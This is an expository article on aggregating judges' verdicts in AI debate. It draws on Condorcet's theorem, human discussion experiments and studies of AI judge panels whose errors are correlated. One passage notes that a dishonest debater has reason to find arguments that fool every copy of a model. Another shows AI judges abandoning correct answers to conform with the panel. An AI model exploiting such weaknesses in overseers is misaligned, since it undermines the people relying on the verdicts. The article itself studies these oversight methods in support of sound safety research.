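The case for voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose each judge has the same probability *p* of picking the correct answer from two, and their mistakes are independent. If *p* is above one-half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. If *p* is below one-half, the majority does worse than a single judge, and adding judges makes it worse still.

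With five judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68%.

If judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. Voting after a debate therefore helps only if the debate leaves most judges favoring the right answer.

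Independence is the harder condition to meet, since judges who read the same transcript can all fall for the same argument. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, five judges would be no better than one. Suppose instead that each judge is right 80% of the time on two-thirds of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. A single judge is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 94% of the time on the ordinary questions but only 6% on the misleading ones, for an average of 65%. Even an enormous panel can't do better than 67%, because it gets nearly every misleading question wrong.

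Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, asked whether groups are more biased than individuals. They found no general pattern in earlier experiments, so they used Davis's method of comparing decision rules to predict when groups would enlarge a bias and when they would shrink it. The answer depended on the size of the group, the kind and strength of the bias, what individuals initially thought, and, most of all, how the group reached its decision.

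Majority voting can amplify or shrink the effect of a rhetorical trick, depending on how evenly the judges would otherwise be split. Liu and colleagues found a rhetorical style that moved individual verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. If it moved judges from an even split to 58.6% in favour of the side using it, a majority of five would favour that side 66% of the time, so voting would nearly double the effect. In a one-sided debate, where a trick raises individual support from 90% to 95%, the chance that a majority favours that side would rise only from 99.1% to 99.9%.

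The decision rule can matter even more. If 80% of people share a bias that leads them to the wrong answer, a group of five that decides by majority will give that answer 94% of the time. Under a "truth wins" rule, where one correct member is enough, the group will give the wrong answer only 33% of the time. *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* reports experiments in which majority rule worked well on some problems but failed to reduce individual bias on the most difficult ones.

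### When discussion beats a vote

In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) tested discussion on 1,958 visitors to science fairs in 11 French towns. Groups averaging 59 people thought about a problem in silence for about five minutes, then discussed it with the people sitting around them. Some groups got the Linda puzzle, and others got a version of the bat-and-ball problem. Most members were right in only two of the 13 groups before the discussion, and in all 13 afterwards.

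A vote before the discussion would have failed in the other 11 groups. On the Linda puzzle, no group started with more than 17% of its members right, but every group finished with at least 75% right. Time alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. In an earlier experiment that Mercier and Claidière describe, people who talked to their neighbours improved faster than people who could only see their neighbours' answers.

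Discussion helped less with facts that nobody could demonstrate. The average estimate of the number of lifts in the Empire State Building improved in all six groups. Individuals' typical error on the number of goals in the 2010 football World Cup fell from 96 goals to 52, but the average estimate moved closer to the truth in two groups and further away in the other two. Most people had underestimated the number of lifts, so discussion could correct a shared error. When they discussed the goals, people mainly gave up extreme guesses, which had already cancelled out in the average.

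Debate judges choose between answers rather than estimate quantities. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) studied a closer case, in which groups of five students voted on whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. Some groups voted without talking, while others could first chat by text for up to three minutes. In the table, a statement is easy if more than 60% of students had the right idea about it beforehand, and hard if less than 40% did.

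| Statements | Individual votes, no chat | Majority, no chat | Individual votes after chat | Majority after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

Without chat, the majority was right about as often as Condorcet's theorem predicts, which is 92% of the time on easy statements and 20% on hard ones. Chat made individual votes more accurate at every level of difficulty. If those votes had still been independent, a majority of the five students would have been right about 95% of the time on easy statements. It was right only 83% of the time, hardly more often than one member, because the students had come to agree with each other during the chat.

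Chat raised the majority's accuracy from 53% to 60% across all the statements, but that average depends on the mix of questions. Accuracy rose 22 points on hard statements and fell nine on easy ones, so chat would lower accuracy overall if easy statements outnumbered hard ones by more than about five to two. Burdea and Woon sorted the statements by difficulty using the students' own answers and treat this part of their analysis as exploratory, but the pattern held when they left out the very easiest and hardest statements.

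Splitting a large panel into several separate groups can keep some of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgment. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event for estimates such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then had one minute to agree on an answer in groups of five. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individuals' first answers.

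Discussion brought people within each group closer together but pushed the groups further apart, so the groups' errors could still cancel out. A single group's answer was no better than the average of five people's first guesses. Group answers had an advantage only when Navajas and colleagues combined at least three of them. On questions that people answered twice without discussion, the error of the average fell by less than 3%, so a second attempt doesn't explain the gain.

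The groups also did better than seven simple ways of combining their members' first guesses, including taking the median and following the most confident members. In a smaller laboratory version, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a follow-up in which groups did better when they broke a quantity into parts that were easier to estimate. People who used the same method alone didn't get the same benefit, even after researchers averaged their answers.

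### What a panel can add after a debate

These results suggest that judges should discuss a debate when a judge who has the right answer can prove it to the others, and vote without discussion when no judge can. If each of five judges has a 40% chance of being right after a debate, and one correct judge can convince the rest, discussion will produce the right answer 92% of the time, compared with 32% for a vote. If each has a 60% chance of being right but can't prove it, a vote is right 68% of the time, while a discussion in which everyone follows one randomly chosen member is right only 60% of the time.

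Discussion among judges should help less after a debate than discussion does in ordinary groups, because the honest debater has already made the argument a correct judge would make. It may still help a judge who misread the question, as the layperson did in Irving and Askell's trial, or who needs a simpler explanation than the debater gave.

Carro and colleagues tried both methods in their 2026 debates about little-known scientific developments. In one experiment, 127 people each read a debate and answered, then chatted with one to three others for three to ten minutes and answered again. In another, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each answer.

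Carro and colleagues calculated the voting results afterwards from answers that people had given alone. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority answer, first counting every vote equally and then giving more weight to confident judges.

| Human judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
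| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| Discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The top two rows give the share of groups that were right, and the bottom two give the share of individuals. Voting, which Carro and colleagues present as the best method with several judges, has the largest gains. But those gains compare votes before and after the debate, so they mostly measure what people learned from it.

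A vote is better compared with one person's answer after the same debates. The voters came from three experiments with 324 participants, of whom 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. If each judge has a 58.6% chance of being right and the judges err independently, a majority of three should be right 63% of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. Voting therefore seems to add about four points, though 72 groups are too few to confirm such a small advantage. Weighting votes by confidence changed the number of groups with the right answer by only two.

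The theorem's result for inaccurate judges also applies here. When most members of a group started with the wrong general belief about the topic, debate raised the majority's accuracy from 19.4% to 41.7%. Most of these groups were still wrong, so adding more judges with the same outlook would probably make the vote worse.

Discussion changed few participants' answers. Of the 47 participants who were wrong after the debate, six switched to the right answer (13%), while seven of the 80 who were right switched to the wrong one (9%). Participants' average confidence still rose from 66% to 71%. Trouche and colleagues' printed arguments corrected wrong answers to puzzles at least three times as often as discussion did here. This lower rate fits the prediction that discussion adds little when no judge can prove the answer, or when the debaters have already made the best arguments.

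Discussion didn't noticeably reduce individual accuracy either, so this experiment doesn't show that voting is safer. Carro and colleagues don't report a vote after the discussions, and it was in votes taken after discussion that Burdea and Woon found the harm on easy statements. It is also unknown whether judges should discuss debates about logic or mathematics, where the case for discussion is strongest. Researchers could test this by showing panels a debate about Wason's cards and asking half the panels to vote immediately and half to talk first.

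### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three and seven AI judges. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The others mixed models from three companies, with each judge assigned a different demographic background. In every panel, the experimenters told some judges to hold the right general belief about the topic and the others to hold the wrong one.

| AI panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
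|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | No discussion |
| Three copies, vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | No discussion |
| Three copies, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies, discussion until they agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed judges, discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed judges, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

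The voting figures are weak evidence of how well AI judges would vote without instructed beliefs. The experimenters gave the wrong belief to the majority in half of the panels, so a vote could hardly be right much more than half the time. Without an instructed belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time after a debate.

The discussion results are more informative because they show which judges changed their answers. When judges could keep their own answers, minority judges switched 25% of the time and majority judges 8%. When the panel had to agree, minority judges switched 54% of the time. They were conforming, and they were no more likely to switch to the right answer than away from it. In panels of three copies, minority judges who were right gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it 18% of the time.

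Requiring agreement reduced accuracy most in panels where the majority had been right, from 93% to 82%. Part of the overall 4.9-point decline comes from the scoring, however, because Carro and colleagues counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong. This could account for most of the decline, so the result is better evidence that requiring agreement leaves some panels without an answer than that it leads judges to false answers.

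Mixed panels gained from discussion, and the gain was reliable with seven judges. In those panels, judges in the minority who were wrong switched to the right answer 28% of the time, while those who were right abandoned their answer only 11% of the time. This may be because different models notice different flaws in an argument. But some of the other models also knew more about these topics than Claude Sonnet 4, so the gain could come from including better-informed judges. The judges' demographic backgrounds also differed, which could have mattered, and no mixed panel voted without discussion for comparison.

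*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small AI models as judges that marked answers right or wrong using a reference solution. Discussion among three judges lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested. Majority voting among the best judges added only 0.06 points to an accuracy of nearly 90%.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

The small gain from voting makes sense if AI judges tend to be wrong about the same questions. Suppose the correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the judges always fail together. A panel of *n* judges then carries about as much evidence as

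*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2, the figure that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports for a panel of nine AI models. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened on fewer than one.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges on one set of questions, and 3.4 and 2.9 on two others. Someone who treats a unanimous verdict from all ten as ten separate opinions will therefore be far too sure of the result.

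Asking the same model several times is worse still. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones. Juries that combined different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent, so mixing models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

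These three studies measured the correlations on tasks such as comparing AI outputs or classifying texts, not on judging debates. A debate could make AI judges' errors less alike if the honest debater exposes a flaw that all of them would have missed. It could also make their errors more alike, because a dishonest debater has a reason to look for an argument that works on every copy of a model. Developers can measure the correlation by having a panel judge debates with known answers, and should do so before they treat agreement among AI judges as confirmation.

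Whether extra judges are worth adding also depends on how the verdict will be used. In training, isolated mistakes tend to even out over many debates, so three people may be more useful judging three different debates than voting on one. A vote is more valuable when developers have to act on a single verdict, such as whether a program is safe to run.
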